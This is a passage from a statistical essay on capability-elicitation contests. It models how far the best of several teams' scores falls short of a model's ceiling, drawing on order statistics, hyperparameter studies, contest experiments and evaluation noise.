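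E[M_n] − μ = ∫ (n·u^(n−1) − 1)(Q(u) − μ) du

Subtracting μ inside the second bracket doesn't change the integral, because the first bracket integrates to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the square root of the integral of one factor squared, times the same quantity for the other factor. This square root is σ for Q(u) − μ and (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) for n·u^(n−1) − 1, so the bound is σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

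The next table compares the bound with the expected best score when F is a normal distribution. Both columns give the distance above the mean.

| Teams | Highest possible for any F | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89σ | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.33σ | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 2.06σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 7.02σ | 2.51σ |

For three to five teams, the bound is only slightly above the value for a normal distribution, so no other shape of F can raise the expected best score much above that value. If teams average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected best of five is at most 73.3%.

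The ceiling can be much higher than this bound. The expected best score equals the bound when Q(u) is a constant plus a multiple of u^(n−1), and the ceiling is then μ + σ√(2n − 1). With five teams, a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the ceiling is 90% and the expected best score is 73.3%. The expected shortfall is therefore 16.7 points, even though no F with this mean and standard deviation gives a higher expected best score.

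The bound also assumes that the draws are independent. *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics* (Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, 2004) gives the highest possible expected best score without that assumption. For teams that share a mean and standard deviation, this is μ + σ√(n − 1), or 80% in the same example.

### Why a normal distribution has no ceiling

A normal distribution fitted to the team scores can't be used to calculate the shortfall. Its curve never reaches zero, so arbitrarily high scores are possible and there is no ceiling c. The area under F(x)^n is therefore infinite for every n.

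The expected best of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, as *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2024) notes, and for very large n it grows at about this rate, slowly but without limit. If we fit a normal distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected best score among ten teams is 93%, and there is a 17% chance that at least one team scores above 100%. With fifty teams, the expected best score is 102%.

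If we cut the curve off at 100% and rescale what is left, scores have a ceiling and α = 1, because the curve is still above zero at the cut. The expected shortfall with ten teams is then about 9 points, but the large-n rule gives 26. The rule's estimate is too high because only about 0.4% of teams score within a point of the ceiling, and scores become much more common a little further down. With a hundred teams the rule is closer, giving 2.6 points when the true figure is about 1.9. So even a correct value of α can be misleading for ten teams if the power law holds only in a narrow range just below the ceiling that they will probably not reach.

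We also chose the ceiling in this calculation. Cutting the same curve at 95% would reduce the expected shortfall from about 9 points to about 6, but it would lower the expected best score among ten teams by only about 2 points.

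## What makes near-ceiling scores rare or common

The best of ten teams usually gets close to the ceiling if the tail exponent is 1, but usually doesn't if it is 5. To guess which exponent is more likely, we need to know what separates a good set-up from the best one. A team may have to get many settings right at once, or it may only have to find one technique that the others lack.

### Getting several settings right at once

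Suppose elicitation consists of choosing d settings that a team can place anywhere on a scale, such as how many steps the model may take, how much of the budget goes to planning and how random the model's answers are. One combination gives the highest score, and the score falls slowly near it and faster further away. The simplest such curve is quadratic, which means that a team twice as far from the best combination loses four times as many points.

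Let r be a team's distance from the best combination, scaled so that the furthest team has r = 1. If the ceiling is 90% and the worst teams score 50%, a team scores 90 − 40r² percent. A team is within t points of the ceiling if r is at most √(t/40).

With two settings, the combinations within distance r form a disc, and its area is proportional to r². With three they form a ball, and its volume is proportional to r³. With d settings the volume is proportional to r^d. If the teams lie evenly across all the combinations, the chance that a team is within distance r is therefore r^d, and

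P(a team scores within t of the ceiling) = (t/40)^(d/2)

This is the power law with α = d/2, so for large n the expected shortfall shrinks as n^(−2/d). *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that random search over a ball reduces the shortfall at least this fast, under certain conditions on the function.

To score in the top 4 points of the 40-point range, a team needs an r of at most 0.32. One team in ten gets that close with two settings, and one in 100,000 with ten. The best of ten teams is expected to fall 3.6 points short of the ceiling with two settings and 23 points short with ten.

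Ten settings are so much harder than two because small errors add up. By Pythagoras' theorem, r² is the sum of the squared errors in each setting. A team that misses every setting by 0.3 loses about 7 points with two settings and 36 with ten.

Only settings that affect the score near its peak count towards d. If the score is more sensitive to some of these settings than to others, the ball stretches into an ellipsoid, but its volume still grows as t^(d/2).

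A setting adds 1 to α instead of ½ if its best value lies at the end of its scale, because the share of values that lose at most t points is then proportional to t instead of √t. For example, if extra steps always help, the score is still climbing when a team reaches the step limit. But if every team already uses all the steps it is allowed, the number of steps doesn't differ between teams, so it too adds nothing to α.

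### De Haan's result

In *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981), the statistician Laurens de Haan studied how to estimate the lowest value of a function from its values at random points. This is our problem with a minimum in place of a maximum. He considered points drawn uniformly and a function with a single lowest point. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* later extended the analysis to other distributions and to functions with several lowest points.

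De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, reports that de Haan generally recommended setting α to half the number of dimensions. De Carvalho tried this on six standard test functions of two variables, so α was always 1. With 10,000 random points, the lowest value found for one of the six, the Beale function, averaged only 0.005 above the true minimum.

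The Easom function was much harder, although it has the same α. It is flat almost everywhere, with one narrow dip to −1. The lowest of 10,000 values averaged only −0.33, while the lowest of 500,000 averaged −0.96.

The constant K in K·t^α explains the difference. K is tiny for the Easom function because so few points land in the dip. A low α therefore guarantees fast progress only once some teams are near the best combination, and with ten teams, there may be none that close.

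### A thousand training runs

To measure α directly for elicitation, an evaluator would need many teams working on the same model. The closest case with enough data is the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained models with randomly chosen combinations of these settings and compared the distribution of results with the quadratic prediction.

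They did this 1,024 times for each of three models. They varied six hyperparameters for Llama 33M, a small language model trained from scratch; five for DeBERTaV3, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another; and eight for ResNet18, an image classifier. The predicted shape, with an allowance for run-to-run noise, fitted the best 44% of results for Llama, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18.

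The fit also gives an effective number of hyperparameters, which plays the role of d. Lourie and colleagues always found it lower than the number they varied. They estimated it again for several models, with one of ResNet18's hyperparameters now fixed.

| Model | Hyperparameters varied | Runs | Share of results that fit the shape | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 7 | 512 | 18% | 2 |
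| ResNet18 (images) | 7 | 495 | 36% | 2 |
| ConvNext Tiny (images) | 7 | 512 | 20% | 2 |
| DeBERTa (language) | 5 | 1,024 | 54% | 1 |
| DeBERTaV3 (language) | 5 | 1,024 | 57% | 1 |

An effective number of 2 hyperparameters gives α = 1, and an effective number of 1 gives α = ½. If all seven hyperparameters had mattered for the image models, α would have been 3.5. In the power-law family, the best of ten runs would then fall short of the ceiling by 46% of the range on average, compared with 9% when α = 1. So a long list of settings doesn't by itself make near-ceiling scores rare, because many of the settings may barely affect the score.

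The percentages depend partly on judgement, because the researchers chose by eye the threshold beyond which the shape holds. They also knew in advance which hyperparameters to vary and over roughly what range, whereas an elicitation team may not even know which choices matter.

In a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the effective number falls towards one as models grow. The share of runs that came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of how well the model predicts text) of the best attainable result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

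They also calculated how the number of runs a search needs depends on the effective number. If a search needs 100 runs to get within a certain distance of the best result when the effective number is 2, it needs about 14 when the effective number is 1 and about 858 when it is 3.

The follow-up's fitting procedure did not allow an effective number below one, so some of its estimates of one may simply reflect that limit. For the smallest models, the follow-up also fitted the shape to only the best 7–8% of results. If the shape holds for only the best 7%, there is a 48% chance that none of ten runs lands in that region, and the exponent is then of little use for predicting how far the best of the ten falls short.

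Larger models are not always easier to elicit. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 still depended heavily on the software around it. Much of the difference in score came from whether the software kept the model's private reasoning, which is mostly a yes-or-no choice.

### Skilled teams don't search at random

An obvious objection to the derivation of α = d/2 is that it assumed elicitation teams are spread evenly across all the combinations. Competent teams would not be, because they read papers, start from set-ups that have worked before and drop approaches that fail.

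Part of this objection fails because skill raises K but leaves the exponent at d/2, as long as the teams still lie smoothly on all sides of the best combination. Skill concentrates the teams around that combination, but within a small enough neighbourhood of it they are spread almost evenly. The theorem in the 2025 hyperparameter paper requires only that the search distribution have a continuous density, so the distribution need not be even.

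A higher K can greatly reduce the shortfall. If skill halves every team's distance from the best combination, each team's shortfall drops to a quarter, whatever d is. To get the same improvement by adding teams, an evaluator would need about 4 times as many if d = 2 and about 1,000 times as many if d = 10. When many settings matter, an evaluator therefore does much better by choosing teams for their skill than by adding more of them.

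The objection is stronger when teams improve their set-ups step by step. A team that keeps adjusting until no small change helps will finish at a local peak, though a very different combination may score higher. Its final score depends on which peak it reached, so we can no longer use the volume argument to infer how common near-ceiling scores are.

*Curse of Scale-Freeness* (Masuyama, Dan and Umetani, 2022) studies this kind of search. Its algorithms improve a random solution until they get stuck, then start again from a new one and keep the best result. If the results have a finite upper limit and their distribution meets a standard condition of extreme-value theory, the expected gap to that limit eventually shrinks as a power of the number of restarts, up to a slowly changing factor. The exponent need not be 2/d. The limit may lie below the true optimum, just as the team ceiling may lie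 below the model ceiling.

They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They also tried three stronger algorithms, which alter the best route found so far instead of starting over. On five standard versions of the problem, the gap still shrank no faster than a power law.

*A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (2025) takes a similar approach to two adaptive search algorithms. It treats the final result of each run as one independent draw, however much the algorithm learned during it. But it collects at least several tens of runs, and sometimes a few hundred, before fitting anything.

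So the objection undermines d/2 as a formula for α, but not the use of a power law. For teams that climb to local peaks, counting the settings that matter gives at best a rough idea of how rare near-ceiling scores are.

### One technique that makes the difference

Some improvements can't be made gradually. For example, slightly better prompts would not have let Palisade's agents in *Cyber Apocalypse* interact properly with remote machines.

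Suppose that a single technique lifts the score from 50% to 90%, that nothing else matters, and that a share q of teams in the population would find it. All n teams miss it with probability

(1 − q)^n

If each team independently has a probability q = 0.1 of finding the 40-point gain, the probability that every team misses it is 0.59 with five teams and 0.35 with ten. Multiplying by 40 gives an expected shortfall of about 24 points with five teams and 14 with ten, but in any one exercise the shortfall is either zero or the full 40 points.

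Each extra team cuts the expected shortfall by the same proportion, here 10%, so the shortfall halves with about every seven extra teams. But when teams are tuning settings, each halving takes more extra teams than the one before. The next table gives the expected shortfall as a percentage of the full range of scores, except in the last two columns, which give it as a percentage of the gain from the technique.

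| Teams | Tuning, d = 2 | Tuning, d = 10 | One technique, q = 0.1 | One technique, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 17% | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 9% | 57% | 35% | 82% |
| 30 | 3% | 46% | 4% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 0.003% | 13% |

With a hundred teams, at least one will almost certainly find a technique that one team in ten would find, but if ten settings all matter, the best score still falls short of the ceiling by more than a third of the range. With ten teams, which of the two is the bigger problem depends on q, the chance that a given team finds the technique. If q is one in fifty, the technique is a bigger problem than the ten settings.

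The two mechanisms can occur together. A team may need the technique to have any chance of a near-ceiling score and still have to tune its settings. The chance of coming within t of the ceiling is then q times what it would be if every team had the technique, which multiplies K by q and leaves α unchanged. A hundred teams, a tenth of which have the technique, are about as likely to produce a near-ceiling score as ten teams that all have it.

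Several techniques may also matter at once. Suppose there are five, and each team has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. A team then has a 1 in 32 chance of finding all five, so the chance that none of ten teams does is 73%. But the chance that every technique is found by at least one of the ten teams is 99.5%. If the techniques work together, an evaluator who combines the teams' methods after the contest will almost certainly reach the ceiling, even though the best single team probably won't.

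### More teams or more effort

A team doesn't produce its score in one go. It tries many set-ups and submits the best. Suppose each team makes m independent tries, and let H(x) be the chance that a single try scores x or less. The team's score is at most x only if all m tries are, so F(x) = H(x)^m. For the best of n teams,

P(M_n ≤ x) = H(x)^(nm)

When n teams make m tries each, the best score depends on n and m only through their product, so five teams with 20 tries each do exactly as well as one team with 100. The tail exponent is the same for a team as for a single try, but K is m times as large for a team.

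When a near-ceiling score depends on finding one technique, giving each team more tries can also substitute for adding teams. If a team has a 10% chance of finding the technique, doubling its tries raises that chance to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The probability that five such teams all miss it is 0.81⁵ = 0.35, the same as for ten teams with the original number of tries.

The equivalence breaks down when a team's tries all come from the same part of the search space. Suppose one team in ten would ever consider the right approach, and that each try then has a 20% chance of success. The other nine would fail however long they worked. There are several ways to spend 100 tries:

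| How the 100 tries are divided | Chance that nobody finds the technique |
|---|---|
| 1 team with 100 tries | 90% |
| 5 teams with 20 tries each | 59% |
| 100 teams with 1 try each | 13% |

Here extra teams help far more than extra effort, because only a new team brings a new approach. For example, Palisade's three agents in *Cyber Apocalypse* shared a weakness.

Dividing the tries among several teams can also do harm, because a team usually learns from each try. If a technique takes 50 tries to get working, one team with 100 tries may manage it, while five teams with 20 tries each will all run out too early. Extra teams help most when progress depends on an idea that few people have, and extra effort by one team helps most when progress depends on long development.

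### Seventeen hours and five hundred hours

The *AI vs. Humans* contest seems to offer a test of how much effort matters, since imperturbable took 17 hours to develop and CAI took about 500. If independent tries increase in proportion to development hours, CAI had about 29 times as many, which should have cut the expected shortfall by about 97% with α = 1 and by about half with α = 5. But both solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so their shortfalls were the same.

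This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the test was nearly saturated. Imperturbable solved 19 challenges, so CAI could have beaten it by at most one, and a large difference in ability would have looked almost the same as none.

The extra hours may have made CAI faster instead. The contest ranked teams with equal scores by how quickly they finished, and CAI came 20th while imperturbable came 33rd.

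The hours are also hard to compare. According to Petrov and Volkov, imperturbable's developer used modified versions of two existing agents, EnIGMA and Claude Code, and spent much of the time adjusting prompts. The changes discouraged the model from guessing flags, made it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools it could use more easily. The 17 hours therefore exclude other people's work on those agents, whereas CAI's developers built their own agent software. The two entries may also have used different models.

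A harder test would be more informative, but imperturbable does not appear in the results of *Cyber Apocalypse*. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which does appear, matched CAI in the first contest but solved only a quarter as many challenges in the second. The first contest could not have revealed that difference because all its challenges ran on the entrant's own machine.

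## When teams are not independent draws from one population

Every shortfall calculated so far comes from the formula P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n, which rests on four premises:

- There is a definite population of teams, and the teams that take part are a random sample of it.
- The teams' scores are independent of each other.
- All the teams draw their scores from the same distribution F.
- F stays the same however many teams take part.

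Real contests break all four. Some of the breaks make the true shortfall larger than the formula's, and others make it smaller.

### Who turned up

Palisade invited 14 groups to enter agents in *AI vs. Humans*: nine security start-ups, three groups of researchers who had published on hacking agents, and two frontier labs (companies that build the most advanced models). One research group and one lab accepted. None of the start-ups did, and most never replied. According to Petrov and Volkov, the start-up behind CAI and three individuals also entered without being invited. Only two of the individuals are named in the recruitment record, so the third may be the team that seems to be missing from Palisade's results.

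Petrov and Volkov had expected the start-ups to want the publicity. They suspect that the start-ups either serve particular customers and don't need to prove their skill publicly, or already have other credentials, such as high rankings in schemes that pay for reports of security flaws.

We can always define the population these teams came from as the teams that would enter a contest like this one, but then c is the ceiling only for those teams. If the best start-ups could beat that ceiling but never enter, inviting more hobbyists won't close the gap between c and what those start-ups could score.

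Nobody knows whether the nine start-ups would have done better than the teams that entered. Self-selection can also favour strong teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest used AI agents, and that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. If skilled people are keener to enter, the best score will probably be closer to the ceiling than the best score from a random sample of teams.

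Teams that enter may still not try very hard. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late in *AI vs. Humans* because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment, and he then went back to moving boxes. The delay lowered Claude's rank by several places, since the ranking depended partly on speed.

### When teams share their methods

Palisade entered two of the seven agents in its results, so the list contains at most six separate teams. Different people ran these two agents, and their scores of 14 and 19 were as far apart as any in the event. Links between teams with different names are harder to see. Palisade's better agent and imperturbable both used Claude Code. FCT entered through the invitation to frontier labs, which fits the earlier evidence that it was Anthropic's own entry. If so, three of the top four agents in Palisade's list relied on one company's models.

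Every AI team also failed the same challenge, but this could easily have happened without shared methods. Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the participating human teams solved it. If each of eight AI teams had also had an independent 14% chance, all eight would have failed with probability 0.86^8 = 0.30. Hack The Box guesses that the challenge required reading a running program's memory or untangling deliberately scrambled code. If agents of that generation couldn't do this at all, their ceiling was 19, and the shared failure is no evidence of links between them.

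To see how much a shared influence can matter, we can split each team's score into a shared part and a part of its own:

X_i = μ + σ(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Z_i)

Here Z and all the Z_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z is the same for every team and might stand for the quality of the published methods they all start from. The correlation between any two teams' scores is ρ. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026) uses the same split to study groups of related statistical tests.

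Z moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which team comes first. It also averages zero over many repetitions. The expected best score is therefore

E[M_n] = μ + σ√(1−ρ)·m_n

where m_n is the expected largest of n independent Z_i, which is 1.163 for five teams. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five independent teams is expected to stand 11.6 points above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, it is expected to stand 10 × 0.707 × 1.163 = 8.2 points above the mean, slightly less than for three independent teams. The next table gives the same distance for other cases.

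| Correlation | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get such averages for any correlation, including negative ones, from the independent case. With five teams, the correlation can't go below −0.25, and at that value the best team's expected score is 13.0 points above the mean.

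A normal distribution has no ceiling, so this example can't give a shortfall. Suppose again that one technique adds 40 points. All the teams read the same published guides, which have a 50% chance of pointing toward the technique. If they do, each team independently has a 40% chance of finding it, and if they don't, no team finds it. Any one team therefore has a 20% chance. Five independent teams with a 20% chance each would all miss the technique with probability 0.8^5 = 0.33, which gives an expected shortfall of 13 points. Five teams that share the guides all miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6^5 + 0.5 = 0.54, which raises the expected shortfall to 22 points. Adding more teams can't bring this below 20 points, because there is a 50% chance that the guides are wrong and every team misses the technique.

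In the extreme case, all n teams run an identical set-up. Ignoring luck in individual runs, they all get the same score, so the best of them scores no higher than one team would alone. The chance that the best score is at most x is therefore F(x) instead of F(x)^n. If the population's scores are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the expected shortfall is 20 points for five identical teams, compared with 6.7 for five independent teams.

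### Splitting up the search

Links between teams can also reduce the shortfall. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, only one of which works. If ten teams each pick an approach at random, they all miss the right one with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. If an organiser gives each team a different approach, one team is certain to get the right one. The teams are then no longer independent, because if one has the right approach, the others don't.

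Letting teams see each other's work makes them more alike, but it can also make each of them better. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, tested this in an experiment with 733 people working on a bioinformatics problem. Some could see other people's solutions during the contest, others only at the end. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of innovation policy, reports that people who could see solutions early tried fewer approaches. Their scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered around the maximum.

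The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing is likely to be more useful when an effective solution is already known, and that waiting until the end could be better when none is known. An evaluator who worries about undiscovered methods should therefore probably keep the teams apart at first, then let them combine their findings.

### One team of each kind

A frontier lab and a hobbyist differ in skill and budget, so their scores are unlikely to come from the same distribution. Let F_i be the distribution of team i's score. If the scores are still independent, the chance that no team scores above x is the product ∏F_i(x).

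If the n teams were instead drawn at random from a pooled population in which each of the n kinds of team has an equal share, each would score x or less with a probability equal to the average of the F_i(x). All n would do so with that probability raised to the power n.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the n-th root of the product of n non-negative numbers is at most their average. Applying it to the F_i(x) and raising both sides to the power n gives

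∏F_i(x) ≤ (average F(x))^n

We can check this for two kinds of team, writing a for F_1(x) and b for F_2(x). The right side minus the left is ((a + b)/2)² − ab, which simplifies to ((a − b)/2)² and so can't be negative.

The area under each side of the inequality, up to the pooled population's ceiling, is the expected shortfall for that group of teams. One team of each kind therefore does at least as well, on average, as n random draws from the pool. The expected shortfalls are equal only if all the F_i are the same.

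Suppose there are five equally common kinds of team, and a certain technique is always found by cryptographers and never by the others. A group with one team of each kind is certain to find it. Five teams drawn at random miss it with probability 0.8^5 = 0.33, the chance that none of them are cryptographers.

A mixed group does not always beat a group made up of the best kind of team. If specialists have a 50% chance of finding the technique and generalists 10%, a specialist and a generalist will both miss it with probability 0.45. Two random draws from an evenly split pool will both miss it with probability 0.49, and two specialists with probability only 0.25. An evaluator should therefore mix kinds only when they don't know which is best, and otherwise hire only the best kind.

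Sen (1970), in *A Note on Order Statistics for Heterogeneous Distributions*, derived inequalities for order statistics when the draws come from different distributions. He used an earlier result about the number of successes in independent trials. That result applies here if a success is a team scoring above x, because the best score is at most x exactly when there are no successes. Balakrishnan and Balasubramanian, in *Revisiting Sen's inequalities on order statistics*, give another proof that leads to generalisations.

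The entrants in *AI vs. Humans* included start-up developers, researchers, a frontier lab, individuals and Palisade itself. This mix is closer to one team of each kind than to a random sample. But the inequality does not correct for kinds of team that never entered.

### When more entrants mean less effort

The formula assumes that the score distribution F does not depend on how many teams are invited. But each added team reduces the others' chances of winning, so teams may put in less work. A larger contest would then have more draws, but from a distribution of lower scores.

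Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects in programming contests run by the company TopCoder. At each event TopCoder split the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room in a division got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and people competed mainly against others in their own room.

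The number of people in a room varied for reasons that had little to do with the problem, such as entrants failing to appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem, while allowing for differences in skill. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room's attempt at one problem. 99% of the contests had 15 to 20 competitors.

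Each added competitor lowered the room's average score by 4.6 points. The average was about 283 points, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 8%. The best score in the room fell by 0.9 points per added competitor, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Adding competitors gave the room more chances at a high score, which roughly made up for the weaker performances.

The result also depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field and had a fairly standard solution. One asked how many playing cards were needed to build an overlapping bridge of a given length from the edge of a table, and 82% of the submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields. One of these, about passing and shooting in basketball, was opened by 338 people but solved by only 47.

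| Type of problem | Change in average score per added competitor | Change in best score per added competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding entrants improved the best score only when the problem combined several fields. The difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but Boudreau and colleagues give no separate margin of error for the 2.2-point gain.

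Effort was inferred from the scores, not observed directly. Attacks between competitors don't explain the drop in scores. Competitors could attack each other's programs after the 75 minutes, and a successful attack wiped out the victim's points for that problem, so more rivals could mean lower scores even if everybody tried just as hard. But the scores before any attacks fell by almost the same amount, 4.7 points per added competitor.

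Korpeoglu (2015) identifies an opposing effect. With more entrants, the runner-up is likely to be stronger, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder. The result is theoretical, and any such effect in the TopCoder data was too weak to stop average scores from falling.

### What carries over to elicitation

The effort effect probably has the same direction in elicitation contests where teams compete for rank. Paying teams a fixed fee instead of a prize might not remove it, because TopCoder's contests without cash prizes showed a similar drop. Extra teams probably also help more when nobody knows the best approach, as with a new kind of model, than when all teams would use similar methods.

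The effect is unlikely to be the same size for elicitation teams. TopCoder's competitors all had 75 minutes, so they could vary only how hard they concentrated. An elicitation team can spend 17 hours or 500, so it can cut its effort much further. The study also provides little evidence about going from three teams to ten, since nearly all its rooms had at least 15 people. When Boudreau and colleagues added contests with a wider range of sizes, the average fell by a similar 5.4 points per competitor, but these were also contests between individual programmers.

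An evaluator can also withhold the number of rivals from teams so that they can't respond to it. TopCoder's competitors could see who else was in the room, how skilled those rivals were and who had already submitted a solution. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that organisers might reveal such information only after the contest.

Even a small loss of effort can cancel the benefit of adding a team. Suppose scores are spread evenly over 40 points, and each added team lowers every team's score by half a point. The extra draw from an eighth team raises the expected best score by 0.56 points, slightly more than the half-point loss. The extra draw from a ninth adds only 0.44 points, so adding that team lowers the expected best score. With eight teams, the simple formula gives a shortfall of 4.4 points. But the seven added teams have also lowered the ceiling by 3.5 points, so the expected best score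 is 7.9 points below what a team could have reached at full effort.

F can also change even if no team reduces its effort. If an evaluator invites the strongest teams first, the tenth will probably be weaker than the first. And if the evaluator divides a fixed sum among the teams, each extra team reduces the others' share.

### When the formula is too optimistic or too pessimistic

The formula is too optimistic when the shortfall it gives is smaller than the true one.

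| Departure from the premises | The formula is |
|---|---|
| Teams share methods, or one organisation enters several similar agents | too optimistic |
| The strongest kinds of team stay away | too optimistic |
| Effort, budgets or the quality of recruits fall as teams are added | too optimistic |
| The evaluator picks one team of each kind | too pessimistic |
| Teams agree to try different approaches | too pessimistic |
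| Stronger teams are more likely to enter, or rivalry makes teams work harder | too pessimistic |

These errors needn't cancel. Hartigan (2013), in *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, gives a limit that holds however the teams' scores depend on each other:

P(M_n ≥ x) ≤ n(1 − F(x))

The chance that at least one team reaches x is at most the sum of the teams' separate chances. The same argument works for teams with different score distributions if F is the average of those distributions.

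If one team in fifty would reach a certain score, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten independent teams will reach it. Choosing different kinds of team or assigning them different approaches can raise this to 20% at most, and if all ten teams used identical set-ups, the chance would fall to 2%. When near-ceiling scores are rare, an evaluator therefore loses much more when teams copy each other than it can gain by coordinating them. Stronger or harder-working teams can exceed the 20% limit because each has a higher chance of reaching the score.

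## Measurement noise in the winning score

A team that runs the same set-up twice will usually get two different scores. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. We have ignored this randomness so far. To include it, we distinguish each team's true score from its observed score. The true score is the average the team's set-up would get over many fresh runs on fresh tasks of the same kind, and the observed score is what it got in one evaluation. The team ceiling, c, limits true scores, but the best score, M_n, is the highest observed score.

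Even if every team's score is right on average, the winner's score is too high on average, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as skill. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same problem for decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse*, where someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate.

With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, on average. The excess falls to 0.54 if the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. Smith and Winkler first reported a much faster decline, to 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

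### Five equally good teams

Suppose five teams build set-ups that all have a true score of 60%, and each team gets its own random sample of 100 tasks. A team's result then varies like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The standard deviation of its observed score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The largest of five normal draws averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed score among five equally good teams averages about 65.7%. With ten such teams it averages about 67.5%, and with a hundred about 72%.

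In this population every team reaches the ceiling of 60%, so there is no shortfall in true scores, yet the best score is on average 5.7 points above the ceiling. More generally, if T is the winner's true score, then

c − M_n = (c − T) − (M_n − T)

The first bracket is how far the winner's set-up really falls below the ceiling, and it can't be negative. The second is the winner's luck, which is positive on average. Adding teams usually shrinks the first and enlarges the second. The two could cancel, and the evaluator would then report exactly c although no team came near it. But we can't rely on them to cancel, because the first depends mainly on how rare near-ceiling set-ups are and the second on how noisy the test is.

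The best score also overestimates, on average, what the best team can do. van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that if each observed score is right on average, the highest one is, on average, at least as high as the best team's true score. The highest observed score is never lower than the best team's own, and it is sometimes higher because another team got lucky.

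### When all teams get the same tasks

An evaluator would normally give every team the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores go up, and no team gains on the others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The two variances add up to the total variance.

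Suppose a set-up has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of all tasks and a 30% chance in the other half, so its true score is 60%. With 100 random tasks, the choice of tasks contributes a variance of 9 squared points and run-to-run variation contributes 15, for a total of 24 and a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If five teams with this same profile all face the same 100 tasks, their scores differ only because of run-to-run variation, which has a standard deviation of √15 ≈ 3.9 points. The winner then scores, on average, about 4.5 points above the teams' expected score on those tasks. If each team drew its own 100 tasks, the winner would average about 5.7 points above the true score.

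Luck in the choice of tasks still affects the scores, but it no longer favours the winner. It moves all five scores up or down together, and its effect averages zero over many repetitions.

How much a set-up's score varies from run to run depends on how many tasks it solves only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation method for coding agents, ran one set-up five times on 32 test cases. The set-up passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

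Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a configuration's score across identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from the choice of words. In one case, two temperature-zero runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased a sentence slightly differently. One run then put its fix in the wrong place, and the other solved the task.

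One of these configurations averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. On a test of 100 tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points. With this much run-to-run noise, the highest score among five equally good set-ups would be about 2.9 points above their average, roughly half the overstatement in the original example.

Giving every team the same tasks doesn't remove all the luck in task selection, because different set-ups may be good at different tasks. A team that is strong in cryptography gains on the others if the test happens to contain many cryptography tasks, and rerunning the same tasks won't remove that advantage.

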